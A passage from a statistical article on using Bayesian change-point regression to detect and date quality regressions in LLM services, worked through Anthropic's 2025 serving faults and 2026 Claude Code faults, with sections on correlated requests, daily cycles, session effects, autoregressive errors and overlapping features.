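If the log records which server handled each request, the change-point model would describe the jump on 29 August as an input shift, because each kind of server handled its requests as before and only the share going to the wrong servers grew. Without that record, the model would describe the jump as a behaviour change. The start of the fault on 5 August is harder to handle if no ordinary Sonnet 4 requests had gone to the long-prompt servers before then, because the log would contain no earlier data on how those servers handled them. The model could still find that the server mattered after 5 August by comparing requests on the two kinds of server in the same segment.

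The rise from 0.8% to 16% made the fault far easier to detect. Without a column for the server, the number of requests needed is inversely proportional to the square of the affected share, so a share 20 times larger needs 400 times fewer requests. In the earlier example, where the fault moved affected requests by half a standard deviation, the number needed on each side of the change drops from 2,000,000 to 5,000. Anthropic has not published the real size of the effect, and the share was 16% for only an hour. Still, the calculation is consistent with the timing of complaints, which rose sharply on 29 August, more than three weeks after the fault began. The company did not immediately connect them with that day's change.

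The platform each request came through would also have been a useful feature. At its peak, the routing error affected only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, two cloud services that resell Claude. Traffic from those services could have been a comparison group, since a drop in quality only on Anthropic's own platform is unlikely to come from a change in the model.

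The token-selection fault would have been harder to trace. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. No property of the prompt would have distinguished the affected requests, so the log would have had to include details such as the chip type and batch size, which customers cannot see.

This fault also shows that a change in behaviour may come later than the error that caused it. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem. In late August 2025 it removed the workaround, believing that it had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed an older error in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. A change-point model might have found the right day in August, but an engineer who then searched that day's new code would have found the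 removal of the workaround and not the compiler error.

Anthropic was slow to find the faults partly because its evaluations missed them. The company explained that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported (quoted in Willison, 2025). An internal monitor that stored only features and scores might have worked within these rules, but a person or a program would still have had to score the answers.

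The official account also changed as the investigation went on. Anthropic's public status record, *Model output quality* (2025), describes two faults in its 9 September entry and does not mention the corrupted output separately. Anyone who tested a monitor against that entry would have counted a correct detection of the corrupted output as a false alarm. An entry three days later adds Opus 3 to the affected models. The record also dates the token-selection fault from 26 August to 5 September, a day later at each end than the summary's dates for Haiku 3.5.

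### The Claude Code faults of 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Some users had found the delays so long that the program seemed frozen. The company reversed the change on 7 April.
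- On 26 March, it released an update that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

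The company said that each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. It began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product initially reproduced the problems.

All three changes were in Claude Code and related products. They did not affect the API, the direct connection that other software uses. Hourly tests of the API would have missed all three changes, because those tests bypass the products' default settings, session handling and system prompt.

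### The incident as input to the model

The six dates divide the log into seven segments.

| Segment | Length | Faults in force |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | | None |
| 4 to 26 March | 22 days | Lower effort |
| 26 March to 7 April | 12 days | Lower effort and lost reasoning |
| 7 to 10 April | 3 days | Lost reasoning |
| 10 to 16 April | 6 days | None |
| 16 to 20 April | 4 days | Length limit |
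| From 20 April | | None |

Suppose the outcome is whether Claude Code completed a task correctly. In segment *k*, the logistic version of the model would be

log odds of success = αₖ + *a*ₖ × (medium effort) + *b*ₖ × (session idle for over an hour) + *c*ₖ × (Opus 4.7) + terms for the other features

To tell the faults apart, the log would have to hold at least these features:

| Feature | Why the model needs it |
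|---|---|
| Effort level, and whether the user chose it | Identifies requests that the lower default affected |
| Subscription plan | The default changed on different dates for different plans |
| Longest earlier break in the session | Identifies sessions at risk of losing their reasoning |
| Version of Claude Code | Users don't all install a fix on the same day |
| Internal experiments in force | Two of them hid the lost-reasoning bug from Anthropic's engineers |
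| Version of the system prompt | Identifies requests with the length limit |
| Model version | Separates Opus 4.7 from earlier models |

Most of this information exists somewhere. The operator can calculate breaks from the time of each request and a session identifier. Claude Code sends the effort setting with each request. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, used such records to check that one user's requests had all used high effort.

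With these features in the log, the three faults appear quite differently in the model. The lost-reasoning bug suits the model best because some sessions had long breaks before 26 March, during the fault and after 10 April. The model can therefore estimate *b* in every segment and detect its fall and recovery.

If the log records effort, the lower default is an input shift. Medium-effort requests became more common on 4 March, but the system presumably treated each effort level as before, so *a* need not change. A model without the effort column would show a drop in the intercept. Users may also choose high effort for their hardest tasks, which would bias the estimate of *a* by making high effort look less useful than it is. Comparing users who never changed the setting, before and after 4 March, avoids much of this problem.

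The length limit applied to every Claude Code request. If everyone received it at once, it would appear as a change in the change-point model's intercept.

Although the lower default and the lost-reasoning bug overlapped, an operator could estimate the effect of each because the first four segments contain all four combinations: neither fault, lower effort alone, both together, and lost reasoning alone. The operator could also test whether lost reasoning did more harm at medium effort by adding a column that multiplies the two fault indicators. The main weakness is that lost reasoning occurred alone for only three days.

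With seven features and six change points, the features' effects could have changed up to 42 times, but only a few changes occurred. A spike-and-slab prior on the differences between segments would therefore suit this incident better than estimating every coefficient anew in each segment.

### Release notes complicate the dates

The seven segments follow Anthropic's report, but the release notes show a more complicated history. According to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, a copy of the notes for the March release, medium effort became the default for Max and Team subscribers on Opus 4.6. The same release removed Opus 4 and 4.1 from Claude Code on Anthropic's own API and moved anyone still using them to Opus 4.6. Unless a change-point model includes both the old and the new AI model as features, it could attribute the effect of that move to lower effort.

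Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists the return to high effort on 7 April for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who paid by API key or through a cloud service, but not for Pro or Max subscribers. Anthropic's later release notes record the return for Pro and Max subscribers on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which ClaudeKit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026) dates to 22 April. For these subscribers, the lower default lasted about two weeks longer than the incident report implies, including both later periods that the table marks as free of faults. A model that found a seventh change point on 22 April would therefore be right, even though the company's report doesn't mention it.

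An estimated date can also easily match a release by chance. According to the Changelog, Anthropic released 17 versions of Claude Code on 13 days between 1 and 18 April, so a date chosen at random from that period would have a 72% chance of falling on a release day.

Even the right release may contain several possible causes. Version 2.1.101, which fixed the lost-reasoning bug on 10 April, also fixed a fault that made large sessions lose part of the conversation when users resumed them. Users often resume a session after a long break. If results for sessions with long breaks improved on 10 April, the model could not separate the effects of the two fixes unless the log also recorded how each session had restarted.

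### Opus 4.7 and the length limit

Opus 4.7 launched on 16 April, the same day as the length limit, so the log has no data for that model from before the limit. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) describes other changes that came with the model, including a new default effort level called xhigh, a new tokenizer, and a tendency to call tools less often.

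Let α be the log odds of success for Opus 4.6 without the limit, and *m* the combined effect of switching to Opus 4.7 and its new defaults. The limit changes the log odds by *l*₄.₆ on the old model and *l*₄.₇ on the new one. If nothing else changes, the log contains this information:

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 16 April | α | No data |
| 16 to 20 April | α + *l*₄.₆ | α + *m* + *l*₄.₇ |
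| From 20 April | α | α + *m* |

For Opus 4.6, the operator can estimate the effect of the limit once enough tasks have come in after 16 April. For Opus 4.7, the operator can estimate only the sum *m* + *l*₄.₇ from the first four days of data. A poor result could come from the model, the limit or both, and more traffic in those days would not separate the two effects. The operator can separate them only after 20 April, when the same model runs without the limit.

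Using the estimate from Opus 4.6 to fill the gap assumes that the limit harmed both models equally. The limit might well have affected Opus 4.7 more, since Anthropic added the instruction because it considered that model more verbose. The people who switched on launch day may also have had harder tasks than those who stayed.

A joint model would still give an inclusion probability for Opus 4.7 in the segments before 16 April, but that probability would come entirely from the prior.

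Anthropic settled the question by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations on each version. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This comparison doesn't depend on who used which model or on what else changed that day, so it is better evidence about the cause than any analysis of the log. A better use of the log would have been to prompt the experiment sooner.

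### How many graded tasks a 3-point drop needs

Suppose Claude Code normally succeeds at 70% of tasks and the length limit reduces that to 67%. For a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the number of tasks needed on each side is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,800

Anthropic did not say whether "3%" means three percentage points or 3% of the original score, and it did not report the original score or the number of tasks. If the drop is relative, a 70% success rate would fall to 67.9%, and the required sample size would double to about 7,600.

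Collecting 3,800 graded tasks in four days would take about 950 a day. With a very long record from before the change, about 1,900 tasks afterwards would be enough, but Opus 4.7 had no such record. These figures assume that the drop affects all tasks. If it affected only a tenth of them, and the operator could not tell which, the operator would need about 100 times as many.

The change-point model requires stronger evidence than this test. If success rates were 70% and 67% across 3,800 tasks on each side of the change, the Bayes factor with flat priors would be only about 1.4, even if the date were chosen in advance. Reaching the Bayes factor of 540 calculated from the endpoint study would take about 10,000 tasks on each side, and more if the model also had to search for the date and the features. Narrower priors would reduce the number of tasks needed.

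An experiment needs fewer tasks if it runs the same ones under both prompts. If success under the two prompts has a correlation of 0.7, about 1,100 tasks are enough. That is still a large number of realistic programming tasks, which may help explain why Anthropic's earlier tests, run over several weeks, showed no decline.

For some faults, measuring a different outcome would help more than collecting a larger sample. The lost-reasoning bug also made requests miss the cache, a store of earlier input that makes follow-up requests cheaper. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. If, for example, the bug raised the share of cache misses from 5% to 95% on turns that followed a long break, each such turn would provide about as much evidence as 1,300 graded tasks with a 3-point drop. A handful of sessions would then be enough to date the change, without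 grading any answers.

The length limit should have shortened answers immediately. For Opus 4.6, a chart of words per answer would probably have shown the change within hours, but not whether it did any harm. Opus 4.7 had no earlier answer lengths to compare with.

### What the incident reports leave out

Company reports are the only public source that gives both the causes and the dates of such faults in any detail. These incidents would make good test cases for a change-point model if the companies also released the logs. Neither report contains request-level data, so nobody outside Anthropic can fit the model to the incidents or check whether its probabilities would have been right.

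The reports also cover only faults that somebody found, which are likely to be larger, longer-lasting or more annoying to users than those nobody noticed. A monitor that detected all six of the Anthropic faults could still miss most of the smaller ones. False alarms are also hard to measure, because a period without a reported fault may still contain one, and an alarm during that period may be correct.

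Some evidence suggests the 2026 report is incomplete. Cherny read five transcripts from a user who had complained and found that the turns with invented details contained no reasoning, although every request had asked for high effort. He suspected the feature that lets the model decide how much to think on each turn, which is not among the report's three causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* also describes users' claims that Claude Code passed tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than people expected, and that the instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after 20 April. If the second claim is right, the last change point in the table is wrong for at least some users.

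The size of the decline is uncertain too. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, told Forbes his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic's 3% figure covers only the length limit, on one evaluation, while Kennedy's combines defects, security problems and completion rates in his team's work. The two figures don't contradict each other, but neither gives the true coefficient for any of the three faults.

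The nearest evidence to request-level records comes from a user, Stella Laurenzo. InfoQ reports that she analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, with less reasoning. The files record individual actions in order, as a change-point model requires. But they come from a heavy user whose tasks and habits may also have changed that spring, so they can't show how the faults affected other kinds of traffic.

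## Dependence between requests

Stella Laurenzo's session files average about 34 tool calls each. If Claude misread a task early in a session, many later calls probably went wrong too. A change-point model would count each of them as separate evidence, because it assumes outcomes are independent given the segment and the features.

Request logs break this assumption in several ways. Requests in one session share a topic, a user's habits and the earlier turns, so an early mistake can persist through the conversation. Routing can send a user's follow-up messages back to the same server, as in the 2025 routing fault. Requests that a server processes together share its hardware, software and sometimes a batch, so a fault can affect them all at once. Load and the mix of users also vary with the time of day. Xie argues that the unit of analysis should therefore be the whole history of an interaction,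 not the single prompt and response.

Some of the dependence comes from missing features. If errors cluster because one server is faulty, adding a column for the server restores independence. A column for each session wouldn't work, because thousands of sessions would need thousands of coefficients, each estimated from a handful of requests.

### How much evidence is lost

Suppose each session contains *m* requests, and any two outcomes in the same session have correlation *r*. If a single outcome has variance σ², the average of *n* outcomes has variance

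(σ² / *n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

The 1 accounts for the outcome's own variance, and (*m* − 1)*r* accounts for its correlation with the outcomes of the other requests in its session. Dividing *n* by the bracket gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent requests that would provide as much information.

If the error rate is 5% and the correlation between requests in the same session is 0.1, a request has a 14.5% chance of failing when another request in its session has failed. With 20 requests per session, the bracket is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9.

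In the worked example with 4,000 requests, long prompts produced 20 errors in 400 before the change and 60 in 400 after it, for a Bayes factor of about 4,900. If each group of 400 came from 20 sessions of 20 long prompts, it would carry as much information as 138 independent prompts, with about 7 errors before the change and 21 after. The same formula would then give a Bayes factor of about 4. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the probability of a change would fall from 99.8% to 32%, even if the date and the feature were chosen in advance.

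The factor depends on how many requests from the same session enter the comparison. If each session has 20 requests but only four are long, the factor for long prompts is 1.3 and the Bayes factor is still about 390.

If outcomes within a session have correlation *r*, a session of *m* requests is equivalent to *m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*] independent requests, which never exceeds 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.1, even a session with thousands of requests counts for no more than ten. An operator who pays for grading should therefore grade a few requests from each of many sessions. At the same correlation, grading one request in each of 400 sessions gives 400 independent outcomes, nearly three times the equivalent number from grading 20 requests in each of 20 sessions.

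Dependence between requests can also make the model select irrelevant features more often. In the earlier example with 20 features, the threshold for including one was about 3.4 standard errors. If the true variance is 2.9 times what the model assumes, that threshold is really only 2.0 standard errors. An irrelevant feature would then pass about 4.6% of the time instead of 0.07%, so with 20 irrelevant features, the model would select almost one per segment on average.

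That calculation applies to features that stay constant within a session, such as the client. Prompt length can vary from turn to turn, and comparing long and short prompts within the same session cancels out whatever the session's requests have in common. The variance factor is then 1 − *r*, or 0.9 here, so the model slightly understates the strength of the evidence.

For a regular series, such as the average score in each five-minute interval, correlation usually fades with distance. In the simplest case, first-order autocorrelation, neighbouring values have correlation *f* and values *k* steps apart have correlation *f* to the power *k*. In a long series, the variance of the average grows by

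1 + 2(*f* + *f*² + *f*³ + …) = (1 + *f*) / (1 − *f*)

The factor is 3 when *f* is 0.5 and 19 when *f* is 0.9. With a factor of 19, a day of 288 five-minute averages is equivalent to about 15 independent ones.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the right value will differ between services. An operator can measure the factor during a quiet period by counting the errors in each session and calculating the variance of those counts. With 20 requests per session and a 5% error rate, the variance is 0.95 if requests are independent and about 2.8 if the correlation is 0.1.

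### False change points

Dependence can also produce false change points. Suppose the error rate on long prompts is 5% throughout. If requests are independent, comparing two groups of 400 requests gives a Bayes factor of 20 or more in favour of a change in about one log in 2,500. If requests come in sessions of 20, with a correlation of 0.1 within each session, this happens in about one log in 26. Searching over thousands of dates makes false positives more likely still.

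*Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) tested two standard methods that assume independence, PELT and wild binary segmentation (WBS), on simulated series of 500 values with first-order autocorrelation and no change. PELT looks for the set of change points with the best fit after a penalty for each one, and WBS tests many randomly chosen stretches of the series. The table gives the average number of change points each method reported before and after a correction that removes the estimated autocorrelation.

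| Autocorrelation | PELT | PELT, corrected | WBS | WBS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 3.85 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 12.65 | 0.01 | 30.77 | 0.40 |

*SNSeg* (2024) found the same pattern in another set of 1,000 unchanged series. Without autocorrelation, PELT reported no false changes, but it reported them in 57 series at an autocorrelation of 0.4 and in 848 at 0.7. The package's own method, the most robust of those compared, also had a high false-positive rate at 0.7.

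Both experiments test for changes in an average and don't use the Bayesian regression model, but the same thing should happen with that model. *SCAN* (2026) explains that dependence inflates the long-run variance of a series, which weakens penalties such as the Bayesian information criterion. The Bayesian model's penalty for an extra change point also grows with the logarithm of the number of rows, regardless of how many of those rows repeat each other.

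Raising the alarm threshold doesn't fully make up for ignoring dependence between requests. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) held false positives at 1% and still found that ignoring strong autocorrelation greatly reduced power and made the estimated date less accurate.

Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, found the same problem in three series from telecommunications equipment, each with about 800,000 observations. They set every detector to the same false-alarm rate. The detector that ignored dependence needed a much higher threshold and reported 889, 813 and 1,340 changes in the three series, while the one that modelled dependence reported 4,030, 2,697 and 2,890. For changes that both detected, the average delays were 29.3, 5.8 and 42.0 observations when dependence was ignored, and 1.9, 1.4 and 6.4 when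 it was modelled. Nobody knows how many of the extra changes were real, so the delays are better evidence than the counts.

### The evidence for daily and weekly cycles

A cycle is a different kind of dependence, because requests at the same hour resemble each other even when they are days apart. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) looked for cycles in GPT-4o. They asked one fixed version of the model the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, and collected 6,930 answers. The question had four options about batteries and light bulbs, and each answer scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The average score was 0.632, with a standard deviation of 0.260.

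They found no trend over the three months. They then averaged the ten answers at each time point and used Fourier analysis, which splits a series into cycles of different lengths. Six cycles passed their significance threshold, with lengths of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together these accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the averages and a peak-to-peak swing of 0.139.

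There was no peak at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by a daily rhythm whose shape changes over the week, which would produce cycles of 21 and 28 hours. The 21-hour cycle fits this explanation well, but the 30.9-hour cycle matches the predicted 28 hours less closely. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times, for example by sending requests to compressed versions of a model, but they did not test this.

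The significance threshold was lenient. For each frequency, it was the level that 5% of 1,000 random shuffles of the averages exceeded. The analysis covered about 87 frequencies without correcting for their number, so around four should pass by chance. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass in roughly a quarter of series that contained no cycle.

A more serious doubt is that the variance is barely larger than independent answers would produce. Averages of ten independent answers with a standard deviation of 0.260 would have a variance of 0.0068, and the actual variance, calculated from the published figures, was 0.0069. If cycles had supplied a fifth of the variance, it should have been about 0.0082. The 20.3% is the sum of the power at the frequencies where it happened to be highest, so it includes a good deal of noise.

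The study therefore gives weak evidence for cycles as large as it reports, although smaller ones could exist. It also tested only one model on one physics problem, and any cycle there may not appear in refusals or coding errors. An operator still has reason to expect cycles in a real log, because the number and mix of users change over the day.

### How a cycle turns into segments

A model with constant coefficients in each segment can represent a smooth cycle only as a series of steps. If the full swing of 0.139 came from one daily cycle, for example, the better half of each day would score about 0.088 more, on average, than the worse half.

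With 10,000 graded requests a day and a standard deviation of 0.26, splitting a day into those halves raises the log-likelihood by about 145. In a 30-day log, each extra change point carries a penalty of about 19 on the same scale, made up of 6 for estimating a new average and 13 for not knowing the date. The penalty for two change points a day is 38, which is less than the gain of 145, so the model would add both every day and end the month with about 60 change points, none of which marks a change in the system. The gain starts to exceed the penalty at about 2,300 graded requests a day, so grading more requests a day makes this problem worse.

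The false segments can also lead the model to select the wrong features. If most night-time requests are in other languages, the model may attribute a difference caused by server load to language.

The usual way to handle daily and weekly cycles is to add the hour and the weekday as features and always include them, with an ordinary wide prior instead of a spike-and-slab prior. Their coefficients should be the same in every segment. Otherwise the model has to estimate the cycles again for each new segment, and a segment shorter than a week doesn't cover the full weekly cycle. If the daily pattern differs between weekdays and weekends, the model also needs features for combinations of hour and day.

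*Online Change-Point Detection in Linear Regression with Autoregressive Errors* removes the weekly cycle in advance in its Bitcoin price example. It calculates the median for each half-hour of the week from a year of earlier data and subtracts it from every later value. Some dependence remained at lags of 24 and 48 hours, perhaps because the weekly pattern had changed over the following decade.

If a server starts to fail on Tuesday but only under heavy load, fixed hour effects can hide the fault because the damage will look partly like the normal cycle. The operator can guard against this by adding a feature for busy hours and letting its coefficient change between segments.

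### Repairs for sessions

The standard repair for sessions is a random effect, an adjustment that all requests in a session share. In the logistic model it gives

log odds of an error = *x*ᵢ′βₖ + *u*ₛ, with *u*ₛ drawn from N(0, τ²)

where *u*ₛ belongs to session *s*, and τ² measures how much sessions differ. The model estimates one variance for all sessions and pulls each session's effect towards zero, so it doesn't need thousands of free coefficients.

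The Pólya-Gamma sampler described earlier needs only one more step for each session. Given the ωᵢ, it draws *u*ₛ from a normal distribution with

precision = Σωᵢ + 1/τ²

mean = Σ(*y*ᵢ − ½ − ωᵢ*x*ᵢ′βₖ) / precision

where the sums run over the session's requests and the precision is 1 divided by the variance. A session with two requests has a small Σωᵢ, so its effect stays close to zero. One with many requests can move further. The sampler then updates τ² from the spread of the session effects.

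Session effects can make the change dates harder to sample. If the current boundary is a day too late, the sampler will have given that day's sessions high effects to account for their errors, so moving the boundary to the correct day improves the fit only a little. An implementation should therefore average over the session effects when it scores a new date, instead of holding them fixed.

Users and servers can also have their own random effects, since one user may open many sessions. All the random effects have a prior mean of zero, so a rise in errors across many sessions should still show up in the segment's coefficients. If the log contains only a few sessions after the change, the model can't separate a faulty system from a few difficult sessions, and its posterior will be suitably uncertain.

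Aggregation is simpler. The operator replaces each session with one row that holds its number of requests and errors, and gives the error counts a beta-binomial distribution. This assumes that every session has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. The correlation between requests in a session is then

*r* = 1 / (*a* + *b* + 1)

For an average error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.1, *a* is 0.45 and *b* is 8.55. If sessions are independent, their likelihoods can be multiplied as before.

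Aggregating requests by session loses detail. A session with both long and short prompts can be split into two rows, but those rows are not independent. It can instead be kept as one row that records the share of long prompts, but this loses the comparison between long and short prompts within the session. A session that continues through a server update mixes requests from two segments. Aggregation works best when sessions are short and the features that matter stay constant within them.

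### Autoregressive errors

For a regular series, such as scores averaged over five-minute intervals, the model can include each value's dependence on earlier ones, for example by adding previous outcomes to the features. Knoblauch and Damoulas's candidate models combine earlier outcomes with other measured variables. Given those earlier values, the remaining errors can be independent.

Including the previous outcome as an input changes what the other coefficients mean. If the previous outcome has a coefficient of 0.5, a fault that lowers the score by 2 points in the first interval will lower it by 3 in the second and eventually by 4. An operator who wants the fault's coefficient to give its full effect should put the dependence in the errors instead. With first-order dependence, the error in each interval is *f* times the previous error, plus new independent noise.

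The calculation starts with prewhitening, which subtracts *f* times the previous row from each row, for the outcome and every feature. The remaining errors are independent, so ordinary regression works again. But prewhitening also shrinks a lasting shift to 1 − *f* times its original size. In the simulations with 500 values, the corrected PELT found on average only 1.59 of three real changes when the autocorrelation was 0.75, because prewhitening had removed three-quarters of each shift.

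Fan and colleagues recover some of this evidence from the first row after a shift. That row still has a pre-shift row subtracted from it, so it shows the shift at full size. If *f* is 0.8, later rows show only a fifth of the shift, and the first row carries as much evidence as 25 of them. Their detector uses this pattern, whereas simple prewhitening followed by a standard detector does not. In their simulations, their detector had the shortest delays when autocorrelation was strong and known.

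In practice, the operator has to estimate the autocorrelation from data that contains no change. When Fan and colleagues tested their detector with a short training period and strong autocorrelation, it did worse than one that ignored dependence. Including too few earlier rows hurt performance much more than including too many, which had little effect. They leave seasonal patterns to future work, so an operator would need to remove daily cycles before running the detector.

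Real change points in the training data also inflate the estimated autocorrelation, because a jump in the average makes neighbouring values look alike. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* reports an estimate of 0.547 for Massachusetts rainfall records when three apparent change points were ignored, and 0.273 when they were allowed for. With the higher figure, the correction would remove more of any real shift. Estimating the autocorrelation from the differences between neighbouring values largely solves this, since a jump affects only one difference. For the rainfall records, this method gave an estimate of 0.255.

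Some series also drift without any sudden change, for example when users gradually take on harder tasks. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) models this drift as a random walk, alongside first-order autocorrelation and abrupt changes, so gradual movement need not be fitted as a series of small jumps.

### A streaming method

*Online Change-Point Detection in Linear Regression with Autoregressive Errors* combines prewhitening with a Bayesian monitor that updates as data arrive. The monitor uses variational inference, which replaces the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. This makes each update fast, and the computation per update doesn't grow with the length of the log.

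The method processes rows in batches and considers four possibilities at the start of each one: the regression coefficients have changed, the noise variance has changed, both have, or neither has. To allow for a change, it resets the affected estimates by reducing the weight of the earlier evidence. In the simulations, a reset cut that weight to about a thousandth, so that the new batch could quickly outweigh the earlier evidence. The method keeps the ten most probable histories of resets. It keeps updating its estimate of the autocorrelation throughout but never resets it.

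Separate resets are useful because an update might make scores more variable without changing the effect of any feature. In the simulations, the method detected 98% of changes that affected only the variance. A version that had to reset everything together detected 17%, because adapting to the new variance meant discarding its estimates of 30 unchanged coefficients.

False alarms were rare in streams without a change. With an alarm threshold of 50%, the method raised none about the coefficients and two about the variance, both in the longest streams, which contained 19,800 transitions between batches.

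The tests with real changes used different thresholds, chosen so that at most 5% of 400 unchanged streams would raise an alarm. Between 4% and 10% of new unchanged streams raised one. In two of the four settings, the threshold for the coefficients was a reset probability below one in a million. An operator who sets the threshold this way can't read it as the probability that an alarm is right.

For changes that the method detected and classified correctly, the average extra delay was under 0.02 batches, so nearly every alarm came at the end of the first affected batch of 250 rows. But every simulated change fell on a boundary between batches, so no batch mixed old and new behaviour. The changes were also large. In the stronger setting, each row after a change in the coefficients provided at least 0.55 units of evidence on the scale used earlier for detection delays, about 40 times as much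 as a request in the worked example.

Batch length also affects how soon a fault can be detected in a request log. If each row covers five minutes, a batch of 250 rows takes about 21 hours to fill, so even an alarm at the end of the first batch may come most of a day after the fault began. Smaller batches would shorten the wait but give each decision less data.

The uncertainty estimates also need a long series. With 2,000 rows and 50 coefficients, the nominal 95% region contained the true coefficients in only 56.5% of simulations. With 50,000 rows, the figure was 91.5%.

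The method resets all the regression coefficients together, so it does not select features. Giving each of 20 features its own reset would raise the number of possibilities per batch from four to about two million, and the method would need a search like those described earlier for feature subsets. It also assumes a continuous outcome. An operator could use it on average scores to raise an alarm, then fit the logistic model with session effects to the individual requests to find which features were involved.

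## Dependence among features, segments and change times

Session effects and autoregressive errors account for dependence among outcomes. Datta and colleagues' model also treats features, segments and change dates as independent, and it takes the requests and their grades as given. These assumptions fail in live services too.

### Features that occur together

The model gives each feature an independent inclusion indicator. As the earlier example of prompt length and client showed, the one-half rule can drop two overlapping features even when one of them almost certainly matters. Code and length overlap in the same way. People who paste in code usually send long prompts, so the columns for code and length are nearly the same. Suppose a new segment contains 500 requests:

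| | Code | No code |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompts | 14 errors in 90 | 1 error in 10 |
| Short prompts | 1 error in 10 | 19 errors in 390 |

The error rate is 15% on long prompts and 5% on short ones, and it is also 15% on requests with code and 5% on those without. Only 20 requests have one property but not the other, and their errors don't favour either length or code as the explanation. The results below use the beta-binomial formula from the worked example and a prior inclusion probability of 10% for each feature.

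| Explanation | Prior | Bayes factor against "neither matters" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither matters | 81% | 1 | 23.5% |
| Only length matters | 9% | 14.6 | 38.1% |
| Only code matters | 9% | 14.6 | 38.1% |
| Both matter | 1% | 1.2 | 0.3% |

Each feature has an inclusion probability of about 38%, so the one-half rule drops both, although the probability that at least one matters is 76.5%. Without the code column, length would have had a probability of 62% and the rule would have kept it, so adding a redundant column can hide a real fault.

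This gets worse as the number of similar features grows. Barbieri and Berger describe *k* nearly identical features, any one of which explains the data well. Each gets an inclusion probability of about 1/*k*, so with three or more the rule selects none of them, even when the data leave almost no doubt that one belongs in the model.

The remedy is to report the probability that at least one feature in the group matters. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* proves that, when a feature has exact copies and is uncorrelated with all the others, the best model for prediction includes at least one copy if this probability exceeds one half. The operator can estimate the probability from the Gibbs sampler's draws. *Bayesian Variable Selection with Structure Learning* (2015), a paper on genomics, computes inclusion probabilities for both groups of related features and single features.

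If the operator doesn't know the groups in advance, they can find them with credible sets. *Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model* (2025) builds these sets from a regression in which exactly one feature has an effect. It adds features to the set in order of their probability of being that one, highest first, until their total probability passes a chosen level. If length has a probability of 48%, code 45% and the client 4%, the 90% set contains length and code. To allow for several effects, the method adds up several such regressions and produces a set for each.

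The prior probability that at least one column in a group matters rises with the number of columns. With the default inclusion probability of 0.38 for 20 features, it is 91% for a group of five near-copies. An operator can avoid this by choosing a probability for the group and dividing it among the columns. In the example, giving length and code a prior probability of 5% each, and ruling out both together, lowers the group's posterior probability to 62%, the same as for length alone without the code column.

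The independent priors on the coefficients cause a related problem. If a model includes *j* near-copies of a feature, its predictions depend on the sum of their coefficients, and the prior variance of that sum is *j* times as large as for one copy. The marginal likelihood therefore changes with the number of copies, although the extra copies add no information. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* argues for the g-prior, which accounts for correlations between features by drawing the coefficients from N(0, *g*σ²(*X*′*X*)⁻¹). Under this prior, the number of copies has essentially no effect on the marginal likelihood.

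The g-prior also makes it harder for a second correlated feature to enter the model. *Comparing Spike and Slab Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection* (2018) shows that, once one feature is in, the inclusion probability of another with a given estimated effect falls as the square of their correlation rises. For small effects, this probability was considerably lower than under independent priors. This helps keep the list of candidate features short, but it could hide a second cause.

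Datta and colleagues tested their model only with correlations of up to 0.5 between features. The correlation between length and code in the example is 0.875, so the perfect feature selection in their simulations gives little reason to expect the same here.

A group probability also leaves the engineer with two possible causes, which may need different fixes. Grading more of the usual requests would separate the causes slowly, because only 4% of those requests have just one of the two properties. Grading long prompts that contain no code is more efficient. If length is the cause, about 43 of these prompts would on average favour length over code by 20 to 1.

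### Rollbacks and recurring states

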